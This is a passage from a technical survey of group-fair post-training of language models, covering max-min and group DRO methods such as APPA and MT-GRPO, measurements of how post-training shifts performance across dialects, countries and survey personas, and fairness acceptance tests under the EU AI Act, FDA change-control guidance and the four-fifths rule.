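Max-min training also has to identify the worst-off group, which takes extra data. Mukherjee and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the worst-off group is the one whose best policy has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads its probability most widely over responses. Their bound on the number of extra comparisons needed grows as $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in entropy between groups, so halving that difference multiplies the bound by 16. But when two groups are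 almost equally badly off, mistaking one for the other may do little harm.

### Training on the lowest reward alone

Even with a good reward for every group, training only on the group with the lowest reward may not be the best way to raise that group's reward. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) compared three ways of combining group rewards: the average, the minimum, and their own method, APPA, which adapts the groups' weights during training. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The groups were countries in GlobalOpinionQA or demographic groups in OpinionQA, a similar collection of US surveys. The models either predicted what share of a group would choose each answer or ranked the answers by popularity.

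APPA keeps a running average $h_g$ of each group's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and gives the group the weight

$$\alpha_g=\frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_k e^{(1-h_k)/0.1}}$$

If two groups have running averages of 0.8 and 0.7, their weights are about 0.27 and 0.73. Unlike the minimum rule, this gives the better-served group some weight. APPA switches to a plain average when the groups' rewards are nearly equal, meaning their standard deviation is about a tenth of their mean.

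On the task of predicting shares for countries, the lowest country score with Gemma was 0.843 under APPA, 0.812 under averaging and 0.808 under the minimum rule. The order was the same with Llama (0.834, 0.802 and 0.801). With these two models, the minimum rule did no better than averaging on the score it is designed to raise. With Qwen, it did much better than averaging (0.786 against 0.706) but worse than APPA (0.809).

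The ranking task was harder. These are the lowest group scores before reinforcement learning, when the model had only had supervised fine-tuning, and after each kind of training:

| Groups and model | Before | Minimum | Average | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma | 0.329 | 0.420 | 0.359 | **0.461** |
| Countries, Llama | 0.450 | 0.431 | 0.417 | **0.487** |
| Countries, Qwen | 0.351 | 0.409 | 0.353 | **0.429** |
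| US groups, Gemma | **0.318** | 0.312 | 0.309 | 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama | 0.253 | **0.294** | 0.270 | 0.285 |
| US groups, Qwen | **0.239** | 0.237 | 0.210 | 0.230 |

The lowest group did better under APPA than under the minimum rule in four of the six rows. APPA's largest improvement over averaging, from 0.359 to 0.461, is the 28% gain that Srewa and colleagues report in their abstract.

The table also shows some failures of the no-harm condition. If the lowest score falls, the group that now has it must have scored higher before training, so at least that group got worse. The lowest score fell in three rows under the minimum rule, three under averaging and two under APPA. An exact max-min solution can't lower the lowest score, so those minimum-rule runs either stopped short of the optimum or didn't generalize to the test questions. Some of the falls are tiny, and the paper gives no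 error bars.

The choice of reference matters here too. Supervised fine-tuning had lowered Gemma's worst country score on the ranking task from 0.434 to 0.329. The minimum rule and averaging both left at least one country worse off than under the original model, although both look like improvements in the table.

Srewa and colleagues attribute the weakness of the minimum rule to the fact that each step learns from only one group and discards the other groups' rewards. Another possible reason is that their formulas combine the groups' rewards separately for each response, while the max-min goal depends on each group's average over all questions. Suppose policy P gives groups A and B rewards of 1 and 0 on one question and 0 and 1 on another, while policy Q gives both groups 0.4 on both questions. P is better for both groups, with an average of 0.5 each. But its lowest reward on each question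 is 0, so a rule that takes the minimum on each question ranks Q higher.

These results call for caution because a separate model's predictions of each group's opinions served as both the training signal and the correct answers in the test. The test therefore can't detect mistakes in those predictions. The paper's fairness index, which measures how similar the groups' rewards are, also shows oddly regular differences between methods. For Gemma on the country data, averaging scores exactly 0.0300 below the minimum rule on all three measures of similarity, and for Llama the differences are within 0.0001 of that. Separate training runs would rarely produce such a pattern, so the index is weaker evidence than the group scores.

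### A smaller gap in the opposite direction

The gap between the best- and worst-served groups can shrink because the two have swapped places. In the simulation by Gopinadh and colleagues, replacing the pooled reward model with separate ones reduced this gap from 15.9 points to 9.6, but the group that had led by 15.9 points now trailed by 9.6, a swing of 25.5 points.

Separate models still did better on every goal. The lowest agreement rose from 40.3% to 63.5%, the gap narrowed, and every group gained. But the groups gained very unequal shares of their headroom. The simulated raters followed their group's preference only 80% or 85% of the time, depending on the group, which limits how often any reward model could be expected to agree with them. With those rates as the ceiling, the group that started ahead gained 25% to 31% of its headroom, and the other two gained at least 63%.

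The reversal could be due to chance in the test data. Gopinadh and colleagues tested on a quarter of the raters, which leaves about 80 comparisons per group and a standard error of about 5 points for each group's agreement, so the final difference of 9.6 points is not much larger than chance could produce. The method also had to identify the groups by clustering the raters, and its clusters matched the true groups only moderately well (0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). Some of each group's data therefore probably went to another group's reward model.

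### Implicit weights in GRPO

Reasoning tasks with checkable answers avoid the problem of learning rewards, but group DRO needs a loss that shows which group is doing worst, and GRPO's loss doesn't show this. The advantages of the answers to a prompt always add up to zero, so without a KL penalty, the GRPO objective is zero just before each update, whether the model solves 5% or 95% of a task's prompts.

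GRPO's normalisation also gives prompts unequal weights that no one has chosen. Suppose the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The standard deviation of the rewards is then $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With many sampled answers, the expected update is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \ln \pi(y\mid x)\,\big|\,\text{right}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \ln \pi(y\mid x)\,\big|\,\text{wrong}\big]\Big)$$

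The bracket is the direction that makes right answers more likely relative to wrong ones, and the square root is the prompt's implicit weight. For three groups whose prompts have pass rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the weights work out as follows:

| Pass rate $p$ | Implicit weight $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | Weight without dividing by the standard deviation, $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
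| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

The group in the middle gets about 1.7 times the weight of either of the others. A group that the model has almost mastered gets the same weight as one that it almost always fails, whereas a max-min rule would favour the group at 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the weights more even, reducing the ratio from 2.8 to 1.7, but it doesn't direct training towards the worst-off group.

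The number of sampled answers adds a further imbalance, because a prompt produces no update when its answers are all right or all wrong. With eight answers per prompt, the chance of this is 43% at a pass rate of 0.9 or 0.1, and under 1% at 0.5.

Panaganti and colleagues address uneven difficulty with Prompt-GDRO, which applies Group DRO to groups of prompts with similar difficulty. Its max-min goal applies to difficulty levels rather than users. If speakers of two dialects send equally hard prompts on average but the model serves one dialect worse, grouping by difficulty may do little to narrow the gap. The method helps a badly served dialect most when low pass rates distinguish its prompts from others.

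### Collapse onto one task

MT-GRPO, the algorithm from *Multi-Task GRPO*, learns its task weights explicitly. Ramesh and colleagues first studied a strict version, with the allowed gap set to zero and the objective therefore pure max-min, on three kinds of puzzle:

- In Countdown, the model combines a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target.
- In Zebra puzzles, it works out from clues which person has which property.
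- In ARC, it infers a rule from three examples and applies it to a fourth.

Since the GRPO loss can't rank these tasks, the strict version uses their average rewards. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer in the correct format earns 0.1, and anything else earns 0. Each task $k$ has an adjustable score $\xi_k$, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights $z_k$ that sum to 1. After each training step, the algorithm updates the scores:

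$$\xi_k\leftarrow\xi_k-\beta\,z_k\Big(J_k-\sum_j z_jJ_j\Big)$$

The bracket compares the task's reward $J_k$ with the current weighted average, so a task below the average gains weight. Here $\beta$ is the step size, not the KL penalty coefficient. If three tasks have equal weights and rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, then with $\beta=1$ the scores change by −0.1, 0 and +0.1, and the weights become about 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37.

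Each step changes the task weights only a little, but the changes accumulate. In the experiment, the weight of the current worst task rose quickly towards 1 and stayed there until another task became worse. After the early steps, Countdown had almost no weight in training.

A simple remedy is to pull the task weights back towards equality at every step. On the three puzzles, a strong pull prevented the collapse and raised average accuracy, but mostly by improving Countdown, the easiest task. On a larger set of nine tasks, the same strong pull left the worst task with lower accuracy than a competing method with no fairness objective. Pulling the weights together stops the algorithm from neglecting easy tasks, but it also reduces the priority given to tasks that need more help.

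### Weights that respond to improvement

MT-GRPO replaces $J_k$ in the update with the signal described earlier, $I_k+\lambda J_k$, where $I_k$ is the task's improvement in the latest training step. Suppose task A has a reward of 0.3 and has just improved by 0.04, while task B has a reward of 0.4 and hasn't improved. With $\lambda=0.2$, the signals are 0.10 for A and 0.08 for B, so B gains weight even though its reward is higher. With $\lambda=1$, they are 0.34 and 0.40, so A gains weight. The two signals are equal at $\lambda=0.4$.

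Ramesh and colleagues derive this rule from a small max-min problem at every step. The policy picks the update that most improves the weighted tasks, with a penalty on large updates, and the adversary chooses the weights. The best update is the weighted sum of the tasks' gradients, the directions that would improve each task fastest. The adversary then gives more weight to tasks whose gradients agree least with this update. To a first approximation, the algorithm can infer that agreement from a task's measured improvement, so it doesn't have to compare the gradients directly, which would take more computation.

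Because $I_k$ covers only the latest step, it can work against the relative-improvement goal. Suppose one task rose from 10% to 60% early in training and then stalled, while another started at 60% and is still gaining a tenth of a point per step. This part of the signal favours the first task because its latest $I_k$ is about zero, even though it has gained far more over the starting model. The experiments also set the KL coefficient to zero, so no reference policy enters the training objective.

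### Keeping the intended proportions

Prompts with no update can still distort the chosen weights. When Ramesh and colleagues used the new weights with ordinary GRPO sampling, they assigned ARC an average weight of about 0.80, but it supplied only about 45% of the prompts that affected the model. MT-GRPO therefore builds each batch with a ratio-preserving sampler:

1. Draw a target number of useful prompts for each task, according to the task weights.
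2. Estimate the fraction $\rho_k$ of each task's prompts that produce no update, and multiply the task's sampling rate by $1/(1-\rho_k)$, up to a factor of 5.
3. Generate answers to about three times as many prompts as the batch needs, and discard those whose answers all earn the same reward.
4. Draw more prompts for any task that is still short, up to a fixed number of rounds.
5. Trim the surplus.

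For example, suppose ARC and Zebra should each supply half the batch, but 80% of ARC prompts and 20% of Zebra prompts produce no update. The factors are 5 and 1.25, so the sampler draws 80% of its prompts from ARC and 20% from Zebra. Of every 100 prompts drawn, 16 from each task produce an update.

Without the sampler's fixed proportions, MT-GRPO's accuracy on ARC was 62.4% instead of 64.8%. ARC had a higher average weight (0.63 against 0.43) but a smaller share of the batch (0.36 against 0.43). The extra sampling made each training step about 10% slower than with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that also replaces prompts that produce no update but doesn't control the proportions of the tasks.

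### Results on reasoning tasks

Ramesh and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B on the three puzzles at medium difficulty. Their main measure was accuracy on the worst task, which tests the max-min goal:

| Method | Replaces prompts with no update | Keeps task proportions | Adapts task weights | Worst-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | no | no | no | 30.3% |
| GRPO with adaptive weights | no | no | yes | 41.9% |
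| DAPO | yes | no | no | 52.6% |
| GRPO with the new sampler | yes | yes | no | 54.6% |
| MT-GRPO, $\lambda=0.25$ | yes | yes | yes | 58.8% |

MT-GRPO's accuracy on the worst task is 28 points higher than GRPO's and 6 points higher than DAPO's. Using the new sampler with equal weights raised accuracy by 24 points over GRPO, and adding adaptive weights contributed the other 4. DAPO, which has no fairness objective, raised it by 22 points over GRPO.

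Adaptive weights without the sampler raised accuracy on the worst task by about 12 points over GRPO but lowered average accuracy from 52.0% to 43.9%. The sampler with equal weights raised the average to 68.9%, compared with 65.2% for DAPO, so keeping the proportions right would benefit even a developer who cares only about the average.

MT-GRPO also reached good worst-task performance sooner. After 80 hours of training, with $\lambda=0.2$, it had an average accuracy of 60.6% and a worst-task accuracy of 53.6%, compared with 59.4% and 43.2% for DAPO. At that point, it was doing better on the worst task without a lower average. MT-GRPO passed 50% on its worst task after 38.6 hours, while DAPO took 98 hours.

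The second experiment used easy, medium and hard versions of each puzzle, which made nine tasks. With $\lambda=1.2$, MT-GRPO reached 46.3% accuracy on its worst task, 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO. Raising $\lambda$ helped the worst task but lowered average accuracy. Training on one kind of puzzle after another gave a worst-task accuracy of at most 41.1%. The model also lost some of its skill on earlier puzzles when it moved to later ones, and how much it lost depended on the order.

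With 200 test puzzles for each task, an accuracy near 55% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a 6-point lead over DAPO in one experiment would be weak evidence by itself. A third experiment, in which the larger Qwen2.5-7B was trained on ARC, competition mathematics, and chemistry and physics questions, strengthens the case. MT-GRPO reached 37.6% on the worst task with $\lambda=0.2$ and 33.1% with $\lambda=0.05$, compared with 25.0% for DAPO and 15.0% for GRPO. In another test, on questions from four sciences, OLMo-3-7B reached 45.8% on its worst subject with MT-GRPO, more than with any competing method. The comparison uses each method's best step, which favours the several competing methods that peaked and then got worse.

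These results support MT-GRPO under the max-min goal. They are less informative about the balanced goal, because the gap between the best and worst tasks can remain large if accuracy improves on both. For the relative-improvement goal, the paper's average percentage change uses the wrong baseline, because it compares each task's accuracy with DAPO's instead of with that of the model before training. MT-GRPO could score 5 points higher than DAPO on a task and still be worse than the original model if DAPO had lowered accuracy by 10 points.

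## Measurements of group performance before and after post-training

Developers of open models often release the base model and a checkpoint from each stage of post-training, so researchers can test every version on the same groups. These comparisons show how ordinary post-training, which usually has no fairness goal, changes group performance. They rarely show why, because a developer may change the data, the training method and the settings at once.

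### Three dialects of English

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. They used transcripts of speakers of US, Indian or Nigerian English playing a game in which one player describes a secret word to another without saying certain forbidden words. They kept only the games that the guesser had won, cut each transcript just before the right guess, and asked the model for the word.

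Before post-training, accuracy was about 5% for Llama 2 7B and 8% for Mistral 7B, with a gap of only about 1 point between dialects. Two versions of Mistral with supervised fine-tuning gained these percentage points:

| Model | Indian English | Nigerian English | US English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 15.2 | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 20.3 | 27.9 | 36.3 |

OpenChat's accuracy was about 28% for Indian English, 36% for Nigerian English and 44% for US English. The largest gap between dialects in any post-trained model was 17.1 points. Later preference tuning changed accuracy much less, so most of the gap came from learning to imitate example answers.

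OpenChat meets the no-harm condition and raises the lowest score by about 20 points, but it fails a balance test because the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to 16. It scores 5 to 8 points higher than Mistral SFT on every dialect, but Mistral SFT's gap is only 14 points. A developer who allowed a gap of at most 15 points would therefore have to choose Mistral SFT over OpenChat, despite its lower scores on every dialect.

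The nearly equal starting scores are weak evidence that the base models understood the dialects equally well. A base model may continue the transcript instead of playing the game, and so fail for reasons unrelated to dialect. If so, supervised fine-tuning could have revealed a difference that pretraining had already created.

The same post-training can pass a no-harm test for dialects but fail one for languages. Ryan and colleagues also tested question answering in nine languages, and all four of their chat models got worse in Bengali, by between 0.8% and 12.7%. One of these models, Tülu 2, improved in most of the other languages. Its developers intended it to be an English assistant, but about 13% of the fine-tuning data was in other languages. Only 71 of the roughly 1.3 million samples were in Bengali. On a separate reading test, none of the four models got significantly worse in any of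 the nine languages, so the result also depends on the task.

### Survey answers from Llama 3.1 to Tulu 3

Several later comparisons use opinion surveys. A researcher describes a person to the model, asks it to answer as that person would, and compares its answers with those of real respondents. This measures how well the model simulates a group, which is only a proxy for how well it serves that group. A model could predict Nigerian opinions badly and still answer Nigerian users' medical questions well.

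Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed Tulu 3 through post-training in this way. Tulu 3 is an open assistant built from Llama 3.1 70B, with a public checkpoint for each stage. The test used six questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, and respondents from twelve countries. Each prompt described a respondent's age, sex, country, religion and general outlook in about 60 words.

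Besides accuracy, Ziaei measured how much the simulated answers varied within each country. The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the human answers. A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers varied as much as the human answers, and 0 means that the model gave everyone the same answer.

| Stage | Accuracy | Spread ratio, Western countries | Spread ratio, other countries |
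|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| DPO | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| DPO checkpoint, further trained on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The base model's answers varied about a fifth too much in both sets of countries, and after supervised fine-tuning they varied too little. The distance from the ideal ratio hardly changed for the Western countries (from 0.21 to 0.19), but it rose from 0.22 to 0.57 for the others. By this measure, the first stage of post-training violated the no-harm condition, widened the gap between the two sets and made the worst-off set worse off, while average accuracy rose by 0.9 points.

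Accuracy can rank groups in the opposite order from spread. In the model trained on survey answers, accuracy was 60.9% for Nigeria and 53.5% for Britain, but the spread ratios were 0.11 and 0.87. If 60% of a country's respondents give the same answer, a model can reach 60% accuracy by giving that answer for everyone and ignoring all disagreement. Brazil had the lowest accuracy, at 51.1%, so a developer pursuing the max-min goal would prioritize Brazil when measuring accuracy and Nigeria when measuring spread.

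The spread ratio isn't enough by itself either, because random mistakes raise it. On a held-out part of the test data, Ziaei raised Nigeria's ratio from 0.13 to 0.36 by sending about one question in twenty to a less accurate model, while accuracy there fell by 1.3 points. The added variation doesn't show that the system had become better at predicting which Nigerians would disagree.

The change from the base model may also partly reflect the prompt format, since the base model received plain text and the later checkpoints received a chat prompt. Not every model develops this gap. In the Qwen 3.5 9B family, the two sets of countries had similar spread ratios before and after training on survey answers.

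### Language groups and countries

Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, made a more controlled comparison. They started with Llama 2 7B and six versions of it that other developers had trained further, each on a mix of English and one other language (Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish). They then trained all seven models on the same instruction data and measured how closely each version's simulated survey answers matched the real ones in countries that speak its added language.

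The average match improved for all six language groups. But within the Arabic group, it improved by 3.4% for Morocco and 0.9% for Egypt and fell by about 1.2% for Jordan. The training therefore passes a no-harm test when the groups are languages but fails it when they are countries. The match also fell on some individual questions within the language groups.

Because each language had its own model, these results are closer to estimates of the best performance achievable for each group than to measurements of a shared model's performance. They don't show whether training on Arabic data would make a model worse at simulating Thai respondents, or whether one model could achieve all six gains.

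Jian and colleagues also tested preference tuning across 59 countries, using DPO and GRPO with preferences labelled by people or an AI model. They found no systematic improvement in accuracy or equality. For Mistral 7B and two Qwen2.5 models, all 12 runs lowered the average match, so each must have made at least one country worse off. Ten of the 12 also increased the relative variation between countries.

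One of the two exceptions looks like levelling down. GRPO with human preferences reduced the gap between Qwen2.5-3B's best- and worst-matched countries from 0.111 to 0.096, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The published gaps and ratios imply that the highest country score fell from about 0.59 to 0.55 and the lowest from about 0.48 to 0.46. The smaller gap is an improvement under the balanced goal, but the original model is better under the max-min goal because its lowest score is higher.

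### Matching a user's spelling or dialect

Levelling down can also make a model's replies look fair. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reply in the user's variety of English. They wrote 287 requests in Standard American English and in six other varieties, including British English, African American English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. They tested ten open model lineages, each with public checkpoints from several stages of training.

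Kou and colleagues' convergence score is 0 if replies do not vary with the user's variety of English and 1 if replies differ as much as the requests do. For OLMo-2-7B, the score for British spelling fell from 0.171 in the base model to 0.058 after preference tuning. The score for African American English was about 0.001 before and after. The gap between the two varieties therefore shrank by about two thirds without any improvement for speakers of African American English. The score does not measure whether users want replies in their own dialect, a question Kou and colleagues leave to the speakers.

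Similar replies can hide differences in what the training favours. The researchers therefore took two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in Standard English, and measured how much preference tuning changed the log-probability of each per token. If these changes are $\Delta_{\text{match}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{std}}$, the matching bonus is

$$\big(\Delta_{\text{match}}-\Delta_{\text{std}}\big)_{\text{user of the variety}}-\big(\Delta_{\text{match}}-\Delta_{\text{std}}\big)_{\text{user of Standard English}}$$

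The second bracket removes any preference for one reply that holds regardless of who is asking. For OLMo-2-7B, the bonus was +0.002 for British spelling and −0.018 for African American English, so preference tuning slightly favoured matching British users and discouraged matching speakers of African American English.

After adjusting for reply length and for how likely each reply already was, the researchers found a higher bonus for British and Australian spelling than for African American English and Singlish in all ten lineages. However, they chose this test after registering their study plan, and the analysis they had registered gave a clearly positive result in only two of the ten. The bonus also doesn't measure answer quality.

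Attempts to help one group can affect others. Kou and colleagues repeated preference tuning on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 with extra comparisons that rewarded replies in African American English or Singlish. Matching rose only when these comparisons made up a third of the data, and dialect features then also appeared in replies to users of Standard English. A revised dataset that also penalised dialect in replies to those users increased matching without a detectable rise in dialect features in those replies.

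### Fine-tuning on the five worst-served personas

Czolgowski and Iyasele tried to improve two models by fine-tuning each on the five groups it simulated worst, in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (September 2026). They defined 63 personas by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education. They asked each model 100 times per persona how important God is in the person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10, and compared its answers with those of matching respondents in the World Values Survey.

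The error was the average distance the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the human distribution, divided by the maximum distance of 9. An error of 0.365 therefore means an average move of about 3.3 points. The researchers ranked personas by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to avoid choosing those whose errors were high by chance.

Bielik-11B, a Polish model, had its five largest errors on American personas, between 0.321 and 0.365. For men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, the model answered 5 about 90% of the time, while 37% of real respondents chose 10. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the five personas' most common answers to 236 other survey questions, 1,180 examples in all. They left out every question about religion so that the model couldn't memorise the test answers.

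The error fell for all five personas, by between 14.2% and 20.8%, with a mean of 16.8%. But when the researchers retested all 63 personas, five older Chinese personas had replaced all the Americans on the list of worst cases. The highest error had risen from 0.365 to 0.439. The new highest error was for Chinese men aged 65 or over with a low level of education, whose error had increased by 251%, from about 0.125.

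Czolgowski and Iyasele explain this as a general shift towards higher answers. The shift brought the model closer to many of the American and Slovak respondents and further from the Chinese respondents, 52% of whom had chosen 1. Their results imply these average errors by country:

| Country | Before | After | Personas improved | Personas worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.173 | 0.250 | 3 | 20 |
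| Slovakia | 0.249 | 0.217 | 20 | 3 |
| United States | 0.288 | 0.277 | 11 | 6 |

With countries as the groups, the run looks successful under two goals, because the highest country error fell slightly and the gap between countries shrank from 0.115 to 0.060. With personas as the groups, the run fails the max-min goal, because the highest error on the list of worst cases rose. The run fails the no-harm condition with either grouping. The average error over the 58 non-target personas rose by only 0.019, which wasn't statistically significant, but this average doesn't show the large increase for China.

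The same method failed on Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model whose five worst-served personas were all Chinese. Fine-tuning raised the error for four of them by 13.5% to 24.0% and left the fifth almost unchanged, while the error for American personas fell by an average of 13.5%. The researchers suggest that the model's smaller size or its earlier post-training may explain the failure, but the experiment can't separate these causes. The method may also have contributed, because it trained the models on each persona's most common answers but tested them on the whole distribution of answers.

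The study covers one survey question, three countries and one wording of the prompt. The researchers chose the question partly because countries differ widely on it, which makes a conflict between groups more likely. The 251% increase may therefore be unusually large. It also measures error in simulating a persona, not harm to actual users.

### Why repairing the worst group isn't max-min training

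The fine-tuning gave weight to only five of the 63 personas, all chosen at the start. Max-min training is meant to minimise the highest group error at the end of training, so it must account for any other group that becomes the worst-off along the way. In the earlier toy model, ordinary training left B worst off with a loss of 0.81. Training on B alone from there would cut B's loss to zero but raise A's to 1, whereas max-min training would stop where the two losses are equal.

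Group DRO would have raised the weight of the older Chinese personas as their errors grew. It would have needed training examples for all 63 personas, repeated measurements of each persona's error, and a way to keep the weights from concentrating on one group.

Even with the same five targets, testing every persona during training might have led to a better stopping point. If the highest American error fell steadily from 0.365 to 0.289 while the error for the older Chinese men rose steadily from 0.125 to 0.439, the two were equal at about 0.32, roughly 60% of the way through training. Stopping there would have given a lower maximum error for these two personas than either the original or the final model.

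Czolgowski and Iyasele propose adding a penalty for higher errors on other personas, which would be a soft no-harm condition. If fine-tuning can only move the answers for all personas in the same direction, a strong penalty would mostly prevent improvement for the American personas. But Bielik could already distinguish the two groups before fine-tuning, since it gave lower answers for Chinese personas than for American ones. Training on examples from both countries might therefore improve its answers for the American personas without raising those for the Chinese ones.

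## What regulators and release tests require of a fine-tuned model

Before a developer releases a fine-tuned model, someone has to decide whether it serves each group well enough. An acceptance test is a pass-or-fail rule for making that decision, ideally fixed in advance. The tester sees only the finished model and can't tell whether its performance is as high as possible, so the rule needs to set a minimum score.

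### Acceptance tests for the three goals

The max-min goal becomes a floor $\tau$ under every group's score, and the balanced goal becomes a ceiling $\varepsilon$ on the gap. The relative-improvement goal becomes a minimum gain $m$ over the reference:

$$J_g(\pi)\ge\tau,\qquad \max_g J_g(\pi)-\min_g J_g(\pi)\le\varepsilon,\qquad J_g(\pi)-J_g(\pi_{\text{ref}})\ge m$$

The first and last conditions apply to every group $g$. With $m=0$, the last is the no-harm condition.

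Suppose a company wants to replace a medical assistant that answers questions in three languages. It considers a floor of 60%, a gap limit of 20 points and a minimum gain of 2 points over the current version:

| Version | English | Spanish | Bengali | Floor | Gap limit | Minimum gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 88% | 80% | 55% | | | |
| W | 92% | 85% | 58% | fails | fails | passes |
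| X | 86% | 82% | 70% | passes | passes | fails |
| Y | 95% | 88% | 66% | passes | fails | passes |
| Z | 58% | 57% | 56% | fails | passes | fails |

No candidate passes all three tests. Y is at least 10 points better than Z in every language, yet it fails the gap test, which Z passes. X fails the minimum-gain test because English drops by 2 points, although Bengali gains 15. Only Y would pass a floor combined with the no-harm condition.

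Some developers would fail these tests for reasons outside their control. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model may fall below the minimum score in Bengali however well it trains the model, because the base model learned too little Bengali. A minimum gain is hardest to meet for a model that is already excellent, since a group at 99% can't gain 2 points. A developer could avoid this by requiring each group to close a set share of its gap to 100% instead, or by waiving the minimum gain for groups above a set score.

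### Passing without a better model

A developer can meet a minimum score for each group by changing how the groups are defined. Candidate W scores 58% in Bengali, which is below the minimum. But if the test set has 200 Bengali prompts and 800 Hindi prompts, and W scores 75% in Hindi, the combined score for "South Asian languages" is about 72%. Merging groups can also hide a decline. Jian and colleagues found an average gain for Arabic-speaking countries but a loss for Jordan.

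If a test counts only the questions a model answers, a developer can also pass with a model that refuses the group's hardest ones. For example, a model that declines to answer 40 of 100 questions and gets 48 of the other 60 right scores 80% on the questions it answered but only 48% on all questions.

A developer can most easily game a minimum-gain requirement by choosing a weak reference, such as an old checkpoint or the current version tested under poor conditions. Suppose the current version scores 80% in Spanish with the instructions that customers use and 74% without them. If the developer omits the instructions only when testing the current version, a new version that scores 78% appears to gain 4 points when it has actually lost 2. A developer can meet a limit on the gap between groups without manipulating the test, by lowering the performance of the better-off groups.

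A regulator or an independent tester could prevent most of this by setting the groups, questions, scoring rule and reference policy before training ends, and by keeping the test questions from the developer. Splitting large groups into smaller ones makes hidden declines easier to find, but it leaves fewer test questions per group.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed requirements for high-risk systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and safety components of some regulated products. Fine-tuning a general-purpose chatbot doesn't by itself make it high-risk.

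According to the European Commission's online text of *Annex IV* to the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must document each system's expected overall accuracy and "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" it is meant for. They must also describe what the system optimises for, any trade-offs they made to meet the Act's requirements, and the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. A provider that trained a model for the worst-off group and accepted lower average performance would therefore have to document that objective.

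The people who use the system may learn less about its performance for specific groups than the full documentation shows. The Commission's text of *Article 13* requires the instructions for use to give this information only "when appropriate". National bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can request the full documentation through the authority that supervises the market.

None of these duties sets a minimum score or a maximum gap for any group. *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Under *Recital 74*, that level depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. That standard could serve as a minimum, but a low one for a language that every available system handles badly.

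The Commission's text of *Article 9* comes closest to setting an acceptance test. It requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. A provider could meet this with a minimum performance for each group, a limit on the gap between groups, or a comparison with the previous version. It could also use a threshold for overall accuracy, if that suited the purpose. Because the threshold must be defined beforehand, the provider cannot choose it after seeing the results.

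The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A provider that fine-tunes an exempt system after the deadline will therefore have to judge whether the update is a significant change.

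The same regulation makes group testing easier by letting providers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be effective. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period, whichever comes first. Deletion protects the people in the test set, but it also prevents developers from using the same group labels to compare the next release with this one.

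### Planned changes to medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical software before it goes on sale. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains how a manufacturer can get approval for future changes to an AI device in the same review. The plan must describe the changes, set out a protocol for developing, validating and introducing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

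The protocol should ensure the "continued safety and effectiveness of the device across the intended use populations". This wording goes beyond average performance, but more than one acceptance test could satisfy it. Suppose a device finds 92% of melanomas on light skin and 84% on dark skin, and retraining changes these rates to 95% and 82%. The update passes if "effectiveness" means finding at least 80% in each population, but fails if it means doing no worse than the original device in each population.

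A manufacturer with an authorised plan commits to a validation method before it has the new model's results. Unlike a developer who designs a test after training, it can't pick whichever reference or grouping makes the model look best. The FDA can also object to a badly chosen comparison in advance.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical test in US discrimination law is the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies have used since 1978. Under the rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 38% of female applicants, the ratio is 0.76 and the employer fails. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes this kind of analysis as a statistical method for measuring whether outcomes differ. An employer that fails hasn't necessarily broken the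 law, because the Guidelines allow it to defend a selection procedure by showing that the procedure is related to the job.

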